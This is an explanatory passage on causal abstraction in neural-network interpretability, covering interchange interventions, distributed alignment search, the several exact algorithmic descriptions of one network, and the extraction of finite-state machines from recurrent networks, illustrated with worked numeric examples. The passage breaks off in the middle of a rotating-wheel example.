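# Levels of detail and the choice of variables: why one neural network can have several correct explanations

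## What does it mean to say that a neural network runs an algorithm?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to describe the computation inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. Anyone who has the network's file can trace every calculation that turns an input into an output. But the trace can run to billions of multiplications, and it does not show whether the network compares two words before it looks at the rest of the sentence, or adds two numbers before it adds a third. So researchers propose a short algorithm made of steps like these and claim that the network runs it.

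The claim that a neural network runs an algorithm needs a definition, because no part of a network is labeled "compare" or "add". Philosophers have long asked the same question about brains, namely what must be true of a physical system for it to carry out a particular computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives one answer for both brains and neural networks. Roughly, the algorithm must match the system both when the system runs undisturbed and when someone changes one of its parts.

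### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units (or neurons). The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the total, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations vary with the input.

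The activations of one layer are the coordinates of a point. Two units give a point on a plane, and 768 units give a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted mix of units. For example, if two units have activations 3 and 4, the point's value is 3 along the first unit's axis and (3 + 4)/√2, or about 4.95, along the diagonal between the two axes. The next layer takes weighted sums of activations, so it can use the value along the diagonal as easily as the activation of a single unit. A quantity the network uses may therefore lie along a direction that doesn't match any single unit's axis.

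### Causal models and interventions

It is easier to compare a network with an algorithm when both are written as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the inputs, activations and outputs, and the rules are the weighted sums. In an algorithm, each intermediate result is a variable. The network's causal model is called the low-level model, and the proposed algorithm's is called the high-level model.

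Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the idea with a task that psychologists have used on children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) is also the relation in the second. Two identical shapes next to two identical faces call for a yes, and so do two pairs that both differ. The obvious algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, which in the simplest version are each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

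```
B1 = same(A1, A2)
B2 = same(A3, A4)
C  = same(B1, B2)
```

Here "same" gives 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 when they differ. On the input (1,1,0,1) the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0.

An intervention replaces the rule for a variable with a chosen value and leaves every other rule unchanged. If we hold B1 at 0 on that same input, C becomes 1, even though A1 and A2 are still equal.

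We need interventions to distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answer, because ordinary inputs and outputs can't show which one a network runs. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first, and the total is the same either way. To find out which, we can run it on (1, 3, 5) but replace its intermediate sum with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). The output is 9 + 5 = 14 if the intermediate sum is of the first two numbers, and 1 + 11 = 12 if it is of the last two.

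This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, though many researchers call it activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, while setting some activations to the values they take on another input, the source. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this method with the older practice of probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some quantity out of the activations. A swap changes the output only if later layers depend on the swapped activations, but a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. The paper's appendix constructs a small network in which this happens.

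### The condition an algorithm has to meet

A swap in the network is evidence about B1 only if we have specified which activations stand for B1. This specification is called the alignment, and it has two parts. The first part assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. The groups cannot overlap, and activations that belong to no group are ignored. The second part gives each group a map from its activations to a value of its high-level variable.

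Put together, the maps translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm; call this translation τ. They also translate interventions, since fixing the whole group for B1 at certain activations amounts to fixing B1 at the corresponding value. Call that second translation ω. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, L_i for the network under the intervention i, and Run for the values that all the variables end up with. The condition is then

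```
τ( Run(L_i) ) = Run( H_ω(i) )
```

for every intervention i that the alignment can translate. On the left, someone intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, someone translates the intervention first and runs the algorithm. Translating after intervening has to equal intervening after translating. When it does, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network under that alignment. "Constructive" refers to the way the high-level variables are built, each from its own separate group. From here on, "abstraction" means a high-level model that passes this test, exactly or nearly.

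### The "same or different" network

Geiger, Harding and Icard designed a network by hand for which the circuit above is a constructive abstraction. The network has thirteen variables: four inputs x1 to x4, a first hidden layer h1 to h4, a second hidden layer k1 to k4, and one output y.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)              h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)              h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)    k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
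k3 = ReLU(h1 + h2)              k4 = ReLU(h3 + h4)

y  = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
```

The first layer compares the two inputs in each pair. If x1 and x2 are equal, h1 and h2 are both 0; if they differ, one of the two is 1 and the other is 0. The sum p = h1 + h2 is therefore 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and q = h3 + h4 does the same for the second pair. The second layer provides |p − q|, as k1 + k2, along with p and q. The output is ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), which is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise.

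Both the sign and the size of the weight −0.99 matter. With +0.99, an input in which both pairs differ would give 1.98 instead of 0, and the network would get it wrong. With exactly −1, the output would be 0 on every input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the general theory, includes a larger version of the same network in which the corresponding weight is −(1 − ε) for a small ε.

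The alignment pairs each Ai with xi, B1 with the group {h1, h2}, B2 with {h3, h4}, and C with y. The map for B1 gives 1 if h1 = h2 and 0 if not, and the map for B2 does the same with h3 and h4. C is 1 when y is 0 or less. The alignment leaves out the second hidden layer, which has no counterpart in the circuit.

Now suppose the base is (1,1,0,1) and the source is (1,0,0,0), whose first pair differs. We copy h1 and h2 from the source run into the base run and let the network finish.

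| Run | h1 to h4 | k1 to k4 | y | Network's answer | Circuit: B1, B2 | Circuit: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base with B1 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network and the circuit agree in every row. In the last row, the base and the source both give 0, yet the mixture gives 1, so the swap cannot have worked by carrying over the source's answer. It carried over one intermediate result, that the first pair differs, and the rest of the network combined this with the information it already had about the second pair.

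One agreement could be luck, but here every swap succeeds, because the later layers depend on h1 and h2 only through their sum, which is 0 or 1 depending on whether the pair matches. The larger version has three shapes instead of two digits, which gives 81 inputs. There are 6,561 base-and-source pairs for swapping one variable and 531,441 combinations for swapping both at once, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues supply code that checks them.

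The map can fail on activations that no input produces. If we set h1 and h2 both to 5 on an input whose second pair matches, the map would give B1 = 1 because they are equal, and the circuit's answer would be 1. But the network's output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which counts as a 0. The theory allows a map to be undefined for some activations, which avoids this problem. In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, whose values always come from a real run on some input.

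### Scoring a partial fit

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers also need a measure of how close the match is. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions on which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. If they differ, a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and a low IIA.

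The score depends on the alignment as well as the network. With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 swaps. If B1 is aligned with the correct group, {h1, h2}, all 256 come out as the circuit predicts. If B1 is aligned with h1 alone, only 176 do, an IIA of 69%. For instance, the source (0,1,0,0) has a mismatched first pair but h1 = 0, so copying h1 into the base (1,1,0,1) changes nothing, although the circuit predicts a change. Swapping no activations would already score 50%, because base and source agree half the time on whether the first pair matches.

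IIA compares only final outputs. For the intermediate variables, researchers usually stipulate, rather than independently establish, that a group's activations on an input represent the value of the algorithm's variable on that input. The abstraction fails if two inputs produce identical activations but the algorithm assigns them different values. Otherwise, the claim that a group of activations "is" B1 rests on the outputs after swaps and the researcher's decision to look for B1.

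### Learning directions instead of picking neurons

In the hand-made network each high-level variable has its own neurons, but this is rare in trained networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a tiny network that computes "P and Q". Its two hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers "true" when the units sum to more than 1.8. Suppose the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true). If the first unit stood for P, copying its value from the source into the base would change the answer to "true". But after copying, the sum is only about 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

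We can rotate the two activations back by 20°, which changes the axes we use to describe them but not the network. The first rotated coordinate is then exactly P and the second exactly Q. If we swap the first coordinate, undo the rotation and let the network continue, the total is now about 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for finding such a rotation when the angle is unknown. The researcher chooses a high-level model, a layer, and how many rotated coordinates each variable may occupy. DAS starts from some rotation. It then repeatedly rotates the activations for a base and one or more sources, replaces the base's coordinates for the chosen variable with the source's, rotates back, and compares the network's output with what the high-level model predicts for that swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the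 mismatch, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed.

The gain from using a rotation can be large. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the "same or different" task, with random vectors as the objects, until it solved the task perfectly. A brute-force search for the two-equalities algorithm over groups of neighbouring neurons reached an IIA of at most 0.60, while DAS reached 1.00 in the first hidden layer. The DAS figure is the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to train the rotation, so it is better evidence of how well a rotation can fit than of how it would do on fresh swaps. Even so, a researcher who had tried only neurons would have concluded that the algorithm was absent.

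A rotation is reversible, so it loses no information. This makes it a simple case of re-carving, these reports' term for replacing a model's variables with equivalent new ones. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements an algorithm if, after some permitted re-carving, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Researchers disagree about how much re-carving to permit, because the test becomes very easy to pass if there are no limits.

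### What the definition leaves open

The condition determines whether one algorithm fits one network under one alignment. It does not involve any other algorithm, so finding that one algorithm fits is no evidence that another will not.

The hand-made network already shows this. Suppose we replace the two-valued B1 with a variable that has three values: "equal", "first larger" and "second larger". The map is just as easy to write, since h1 and h2 are both 0 when the digits are equal, only h1 is 1 when the first is larger, and only h2 is 1 when the second is larger. C treats "first larger" and "second larger" alike, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same. The first algorithm checks whether two digits are the same, while the second works out which digit is larger and discards part of that result in a later step. The second algorithm passes every swap that the first one passes, so both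 descriptions are exact and no interchange intervention on this network can distinguish them.

The two algorithms describe one network with one set of weights. They differ because one keeps the distinction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first hidden layer and the other ignores it. The condition allows either choice, so the person who writes the explanation has to decide. This is different from two training runs producing networks that work differently inside, or a single network containing spare copies of the same mechanism.

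## How can several algorithms be correct descriptions of one network?

Besides deciding whether to keep a distinction between values, such as "first larger" and "second larger", the explainer chooses which activations to leave out, which to treat as a single variable, and whether to replace the network's own units with new variables. Different choices give different algorithms, and even a network with three hidden units can pass every interchange test for several of them.

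### Three ways to remove detail

An alignment can remove detail by dropping variables, merging variables into groups, and merging some of the values a group can take. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that these three steps, applied in that order, reproduce any alignment.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) uses a nutrition study as an example. The data cover the restaurant, the dish, the dish's grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein, and the customer's body mass index. A scientist who thinks only calories matter can drop the restaurant, merge the three nutrients into one variable, and merge all combinations with the same number of calories. Carbohydrate has 4 calories per gram and fat has 9, so 9 grams of carbohydrate and 4 grams of fat both become the value 36.

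Dropping a variable is safe because whatever used its value can compute that value from the variable's own causes, so the remaining variables behave as before. Merging variables is also safe unless it creates a loop. If a feeds b and b feeds c, then merging a with c creates a variable that both causes b and depends on it. Xia and Bareinboim exclude such groups.

Merging values is riskier, because it is exact only if the rest of the system treats the merged values alike. The blog post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* explains the problem with an example from Rubenstein and colleagues (2017). Suppose that two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, have opposite effects on heart disease. Then setting total cholesterol to some level has no definite effect, because the result depends on the mixture. Studies that change the total in different ways will contradict each other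 until someone separates the two kinds. (The post's author has not checked the medicine and uses the example only for its structure.)

The same mistake is easy to make with networks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues demonstrate the three moves on a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

```
y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)    y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)    y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

output = ½ (y1 + y2 + y3)
```

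The sum y1 + y2 is the gap between x1 and x2. Adding the total, x1 + x2, to this gap and halving the result gives the larger number. We can drop y3, so that the output uses x1 + x2 directly, and merge y1 and y2 into a pair. Both steps are exact. We can then merge the pair's values into a yes-or-no variable, "is x1 at least as large as x2?", so that the output is x1 if the answer is yes and x2 if it is no.

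They present the result as a constructive abstraction, and it gives the right answer on every ordinary input, but it fails a swap. Take the base (5, 3) and the source (2, 9), whose pair is (0, 7). When we copy that pair into the base run, the network gives ½ (0 + 7 + 5 + 3) = 7.5, while the algorithm picks the base's second number, 3. The outputs differ because the merge treats the pairs (0, 7) and (0, 2) as the same "no", although the network's output depends on the size of the gap. Merging only pairs with equal gaps works. The algorithm then adds the gap to the total and halves the result, which also gives 7.5.

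### An adder with four exact descriptions

When the merges are legitimate, one network can have many exact descriptions. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write down rival algorithms for adding three numbers and test them on a trained language model, with results that come up later. The logic is easier to see in a toy network whose hidden units simply hold the three numbers:

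```
h1 = x    h2 = y    h3 = z    output = h1 + h2 + h3
```

Here are four algorithms for it, with a, b and c standing for single numbers and P, Q and S for sums.

| Algorithm | Hidden variables | Output | Units behind the variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate numbers | a = x, b = y, c = z | a + b + c | {h1}, {h2}, {h3} |
| First two together | P = x + y, c = z | P + c | {h1, h2}, {h3} |
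| Last two together | a = x, Q = y + z | a + Q | {h1}, {h2, h3} |
| Whole sum at once | S = x + y + z | S | {h1, h2, h3} |

Now take the base (2, 3, 4), whose sum is 9, and the source (5, 1, 9), whose sum is 15.

| Variable swapped | Units copied from the source | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | h2 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 |
| P | h1, h2 | 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
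| Q | h2, h3 | 2 + 1 + 9 = 12 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| S | h1, h2, h3 | 5 + 1 + 9 = 15 | 15 |

The algorithms agree for any numbers because the output is the sum of the three units, so it depends on any group of units only through the group's sum. Grouping x with z would also work, which makes five algorithms in all. Every way of dividing an adder's units into groups gives an exact abstraction, and there are 15 ways for an adder of four numbers and 115,975 for an adder of ten.

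The claim that this network "computes P" means only that h1 and h2 together determine P and that the output depends on them through P alone. No unit in the network holds x + y. A network that added x and y first, keeping the sum in one unit and z in another, would pass the tests for P but fail those for Q, because no swap could replace y and z while leaving x in place. So interchange tests can distinguish between orders of addition, but only if the network has already combined some of the numbers.

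The whole-sum algorithm passes only because copying an entire layer from the source reproduces the source's output in any network where every path from input to output runs through that layer. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm the trivial model. A swap can't refute an algorithm with no internal structure, and each piece of structure adds a way to be wrong. Pîslar and colleagues also point out that every task has infinitely many algorithms, since one can always add useless steps.

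### Nested and cross-cutting descriptions

The four algorithms can be arranged by how much detail they keep, with the most detailed at the top:

```
            a, b, c
           /       \
        P, c       a, Q
           \       /
               S
```

A line means that merging turns the upper description into the lower one. We get P from the three separate numbers by merging a and b into a pair and then merging all pairs with the same sum. We get S from P and c in the same way. Descriptions connected by a downward path are nested abstractions, because one is a coarse-graining of the other.

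The first-two-together and last-two-together algorithms are cross-cutting abstractions, meaning that merging can't turn either one into the other. The inputs (2, 3, 4) and (1, 4, 4) both give P = 5 and c = 4, but Q is 7 for the first and 8 for the second, so P and c don't determine Q. Similarly, (2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 3) agree on a and Q but differ on P, so a and Q don't determine P.

Under a constructive abstraction, one algorithm can't have both P and Q as variables, because the groups {h1, h2} and {h2, h3} share a unit. Groups can't overlap because it should be possible to change one variable without changing the other. Here, copying h1 and h2 from the source (5, 1, 9) to change P also changes Q from 7 to 1 + 4 = 5. P and Q together don't determine the answer either: (2, 3, 4) and (3, 2, 5) both have P = 5 and Q = 7, but their sums are 9 and 10.

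Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe a similar case with a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. Both counts include the upper left quarter, so they can never differ by more than 2,500. A researcher therefore has to set them together, and cannot set the upper count to an arbitrary value while leaving the left count free. A single variable that counts the black pixels in the two halves taken together has no such restriction.

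The adder does have a common refinement, a more detailed description from which both P and Q follow by merging. The three separate numbers are such a description, and they are easy to understand. Any two abstractions of a network have a common refinement, because the network itself is one, but this is of little use when the network has millions of activations. The practical question is whether there is a common refinement that a person can understand, which matters later for whether coarse and fine descriptions conflict.

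### Merging values

P and Q cross-cut because their groups of units overlap. Descriptions can also cross-cut when they use exactly the same units. Suppose that the network outputs only whether x + y + z is odd or even (its parity):

```
h1 = x    h2 = y    h3 = z    output = parity(h1 + h2 + h3)
```

The first-two-together algorithm still fits. With P swapped in from the source, the network and the algorithm both output the parity of 6 + 4, which is even. A variable that holds only the parity of x + y now fits too, since an even number plus 4 is also even. This parity is a coarse-graining of P, so the two descriptions are nested. If the output were the sum itself, as it was originally, the parity version would fail, because 5 and 7 are both odd but lead to different sums. Whether values of P can be merged therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with P.

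Many other exact choices lie between P and its parity. We could keep the remainder of x + y after division by 4, or by 6, since either remainder fixes the parity. Neither of these is a coarse-graining of the other, because the sums 0 and 4 have the same remainder after division by 4 but not by 6, while 0 and 6 have the same remainder after division by 6 but not by 4. The remainder after division by 12 refines both. All of these variables belong to {h1, h2}, and we cannot use interchange interventions on this network to choose between them. They can differ in how much of their detail affects the output, and the parity is the only one with no detail irrelevant to the output.

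### Abstractions of abstractions

To get from the three separate numbers to the whole sum, the diagram above needs two steps. We don't have to go back to the network and test the result, because an abstraction of an abstraction is itself an abstraction. Write L for the network, M for the middle description and H for the top one, with τ1 and ω1 translating from L to M and τ2 and ω2 from M to H. For any intervention i that both alignments can translate,

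```
τ2( τ1( Run(L_i) ) )  =  τ2( Run(M_ω1(i)) )  =  Run( H_ω2(ω1(i)) )
```

The first equality holds because M is an abstraction of L, and the second because H is an abstraction of M, so the combined translation passes the test. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) prove this for a general class of models that covers the kinds of abstraction in this section.

So one exact description usually implies a family of coarser ones, and a researcher who has established the three separate numbers has also established P, Q and S. A coarser description doesn't establish a finer one in the same way. The whole-sum algorithm fits any network with a suitable layer, so its success is no evidence for P or Q. The argument also assumes exact fits. When the middle description matches the network on only some swaps and the top one matches the middle on only some, the errors can accumulate.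 Lorenz and Tull refer to work by Rischel and Weichwald (2021) on how the bounds on such errors behave.

### Re-carving the variables

Dropping and merging can only make a description coarser or leave its detail intact. Re-carving changes the variables without losing any detail, as the rotation in distributed alignment search does. Geiger, Harding and Icard give another example with a second circuit for the "same or different" task:

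```
D1 = same(A1, A2)
D2 = same( same(A1, A2), same(A3, A4) )
C  = D2
```

D2 holds the final answer, and C copies it. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses it. In the original circuit, B1 and B2 record whether each pair matches, and C compares them. A reversible map connects the two algorithms, even though they look different. B1 equals D1, and B2 equals same(D1, D2). In the other direction, D1 equals B1, and D2 equals same(B1, B2).

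| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The difference appears when we intervene. In the original circuit, we can hold B2 at 1 by fixing one variable. In the new circuit, no single variable can be fixed to do this, because B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. Holding B2 at 1 means replacing D2's rule with "copy D1". Fixing D2 at 1 would fail on the input (1, 0, 0, 0), where D1 is 0 and B2 would be 0. To hold B2 at 0, we have to make D2 the opposite of D1.

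Intervening on B1 means changing both D1 and D2. To hold B1 at 1, we fix D1 at 1 and make D2 indicate whether A3 and A4 match. To hold it at 0, we fix D1 at 0 and make D2 indicate whether they differ. (Geiger, Harding and Icard give the replacement for 1 but label it as the one for 0.) The right change also depends on earlier interventions. If B2 is already fixed, fixing B1 as well makes D2 constant instead of dependent on A3 and A4.

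Geiger, Harding and Icard call an operation that edits rules in this way, instead of fixing values, an interventional. They require that, as with ordinary interventions, operations on different variables give the same result in either order and a later operation on a variable override an earlier one. The edits above meet these requirements, so the original circuit is an exact description of the new one under the re-carving.

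It is less clear whether the new circuit really runs the original algorithm, and Geiger, Harding and Icard raise that doubt themselves. When we hold B1 at 0, D2 starts to indicate whether A3 and A4 differ, but our intervention created that calculation. The circuit never passes a separate result about the second pair to its output. Their answer depends on which re-carvings are permitted, which a later section discusses.

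Re-carving can also do what merging couldn't and put P and Q in one model of the adder. Replace h1, h2 and h3 by

```
P = h1 + h2    Q = h2 + h3    m = h2    output = P + Q − m
```

This map is reversible and linear, since h1 = P − m and h3 = Q − m. On the base (2, 3, 4) the new variables are 5, 7 and 3, and the output is 9. Swapping in P from the source (5, 1, 9) gives 6 + 7 − 3 = 10, and swapping in Q gives 5 + 10 − 3 = 12, the same outputs as before. But the intervention on the network is different. To change P while Q and m stay fixed, we have to set h1 to 6 − 3 = 3, although x is 2 in the base and 5 in the source. Swapping P and Q together gives 6 + 10 − 3 = 13, which is not the sum of either input. The model with P, Q and m has three hidden variables, so it is no simpler than the model that keeps the three numbers separate.

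### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

The number of correct descriptions also depends on how strictly we define "correct". Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) proposed a loose definition called exact transformation. It keeps the last section's condition on the maps for states (τ) and interventions (ω), but drops the separate groups. Every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart, and if one intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's. Within these limits, the researcher chooses both maps and the list of allowed interventions.

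Beckers and Halpern show that Rubenstein and colleagues' definition of an exact transformation can hold between models that have nothing in common. The definition applies to models that include probabilities for their inputs. If any two models each have a single input that occurs with certainty, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, then each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore first require the match to hold whatever the probabilities of the inputs are, and call this a uniform transformation.

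Uniform transformations still allow odd cases. In one model X2 copies X1, and in another the two variables are unconnected. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting X1 in the copying model and setting both variables to the same value in the unconnected one. Both models then always end up with X1 = X2, so each is a uniform transformation of the other, although only one has a causal link between the variables. This happens because the researcher can translate "set X1" as "set X1 and X2". Beckers and Halpern fix this in their next definition, τ-abstraction, by deriving the translation of interventions from the translation of states. They also require every high-level state to correspond to some low-level state, so that the high-level model can't include possibilities that the low-level one lacks.

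A τ-abstraction can still have overlapping variables. For example, an object with velocity v, height h and mass m can be described at the high level by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Mass enters both energies, much as h2 enters both P and Q, and setting the mass alone doesn't correspond to any single intervention on the energies. The energy description is a τ-abstraction if the researcher allows only interventions that set all three quantities at once. A strong τ-abstraction requires that every high-level intervention be allowed. Constructive abstraction also requires that each high-level variable have its own separate group of low-level variables.

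| Definition | What it adds | A description it admits and the next one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | The two translations agree on the allowed interventions | Two unrelated models, if nobody may intervene |
| Uniform transformation | Agreement for all input probabilities | Two models that disagree about whether X1 causes X2 |
| τ-abstraction | The translation of states fixes the translation of interventions | The two energies, or the two pixel counts |
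| Strong τ-abstraction | Every high-level intervention is available | Possibly none, in Beckers and Halpern's view |
| Constructive abstraction | Each variable has its own group of low-level variables | |

Lorenz and Tull define mechanism-level abstraction, which is stricter than constructive abstraction. It requires each rule of the algorithm to match an identifiable piece of the network. The adder's four algorithms meet this requirement, because "P = x + y" corresponds to the two units h1 and h2, and "output = P + c" to the final addition. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often other examples would meet it. Interchange tests never use activations that no input produces, so they support something slightly weaker than constructive abstraction.

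Lorenz and Tull say that researchers have not agreed on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice, but thought that some applications would need weaker notions.

### When the groups themselves change

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical exceptions, every strong τ-abstraction is constructive. If so, any well-behaved high-level description could be built from fixed groups of low-level variables. In the blog post *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth argued that the conjecture was probably wrong because fixed groups can't handle a change in ontology, meaning the basic objects that a description is about.

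Wentworth's example is a fluid made of particles. One description records the position and momentum of each particle. Another records how much mass and momentum is at each place. He treats the two as equivalent because they contain the same information. A model of the fluid has variables for places, so each of its variables corresponds to a fixed group of variables in the description by place. But in the description by particle, the group for a given place would have to be whichever particles are there now. That group changes as the particles move, so no fixed division of the particles into groups matches the fluid model.

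In the comments below the post, Wentworth reported that the example's step from particles to fluid is not even a τ-abstraction, so it can't be a counterexample to the conjecture. He offered another example, in which the low-level model scrambles the order of some variables and also stores the scrambling order, while the high-level model contains the same variables unscrambled. Each unscrambled variable depends on the stored order, so the groups of low-level variables that correspond to them would all include it. Wentworth was fairly confident that this was a strong τ-abstraction, but he did not prove that no other translation would make it constructive. One commenter, who had also suspected that the conjecture was false, said that his own attempts at a counterexample had all failed.

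The general point is sounder than the fluid example, because the location of a variable can depend on the values of other variables. Wentworth suggested letting the groups vary with those values. Re-carving can achieve the same effect with fixed groups. In the scrambled model, we can replace the scrambled variables with unscrambled ones, keep the stored order so that no information is lost, and then apply the fixed groups. Lorenz and Tull formalize this as a reversible map followed by a constructive abstraction. They require the re-carved model to have no loops and the map to translate the inputs separately from everything else. Many maps meet these conditions, and different maps can lead to different algorithms for the same network.

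## What happened when finite-state machines were read off recurrent networks?

Researchers met this problem long before anyone defined causal abstraction. Around 1990, they trained recurrent networks on artificial languages and wanted to know which rules the networks had learned. They divided activation space into regions and treated each region as one state of a finite-state machine. The machine they got depended on how they drew the regions.

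### From activations to machine states

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of activations, its state vector, and computes a new state vector from the old one and the next symbol. An output unit uses the current vector to compute an answer, such as whether the string so far belongs to a given language. A language here is a set of strings, such as all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s.

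A finite-state machine does the same job with a finite list of states. It has a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. To check for an even number of 1s, it needs only the states "even" and "odd". Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. A machine is deterministic if each combination of state and symbol leads to exactly one next state.

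Cleeremans and colleagues (1989) and Giles and colleagues (1992) were among the first to read finite-state machines off trained networks. Researchers usually ran the network on many strings, recorded its state vectors and grouped them into regions, each of which became a state of the machine. If reading a 1 took the vectors in region 5 to region 2, the machine got an arrow labeled 1 from state 5 to state 2. This method coarse-grains by merging values and is exact only if all the vectors in a region lead to the same later behavior.

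### Nearby vectors that drift apart

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that nearby vectors often don't behave alike. His example is a three-unit network with no input symbols that outputs A if the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step the points began to fall on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole set of states the network visits.

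Another of his examples is easier to check by hand. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Region A is the lowest third of the range, B the middle third and C the highest. Two points that start 0.001 apart stay together for seven steps and then separate:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
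| One point | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| Its neighbor | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 | 0.056 |
| Regions | A, A | B, B | A, A | B, B | C, C | B, B | A, A | B, B | C, A |

Smaller regions only delay the separation. If we cut the range into any finite number of intervals, at least two, doubling stretches the longest one to twice its length or over the entire range, so its points can't all land in one interval. The extracted machine is therefore nondeterministic, even though the system itself is deterministic. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) treats this as the normal result of dividing a deterministic system's states into finitely many groups.

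Kolen's examples prove that this can happen, but he did not train them on a language. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested networks with only two hidden units that had learned one of seven simple languages Masaru Tomita introduced in 1982. Their procedure starts with two regions, the vectors that the network accepts and those it rejects. Whenever one symbol takes vectors from the same region to different regions, the procedure splits that region. If the splitting stops, the resulting finite-state machine models the network exactly. The splitting never stops if the network's language is not regular, meaning that no finite-state machine recognizes it.

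A computer can only do this approximately, so Blair and Pollack rounded the vectors to a grid and compared the results from two grids. If the machine gets more states as the grid gets finer, that suggests no finite machine fits the network.

| Language | States in Tomita's smallest machine | Largest machine, 200 × 200 grid | Largest machine, 500 × 500 grid | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
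| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 | Still no finite machine |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 | Still no finite machine |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 states |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 | |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 states |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 | Still no finite machine |

So Kolen's worry applied to some trained networks and not to others. For language 4, one round of training changed the weights by a total of 0.004 and reduced the extracted machine from 2,564 states to four. Blair and Pollack also cite a result by Casey (1996) that a fine enough grid will recover the machine if the network robustly behaves like one. But a researcher can't tell from a single choice of regions whether extraction is sound for a given network.

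### The rotating point

Kolen also argued that the choice of regions can change what *kind* of machine we infer. Imagine a white dot on a wheel that turns at a constant speed. At regular intervals we write r if the dot is to the right of a dividing line and l if it is to the left. Suppose that the wheel turns 54° between readings, that the right side runs from 0° to 180°, and that the dot starts at 10°. The readings are

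```
rrrr lll   rrr llll   rrr lll
```

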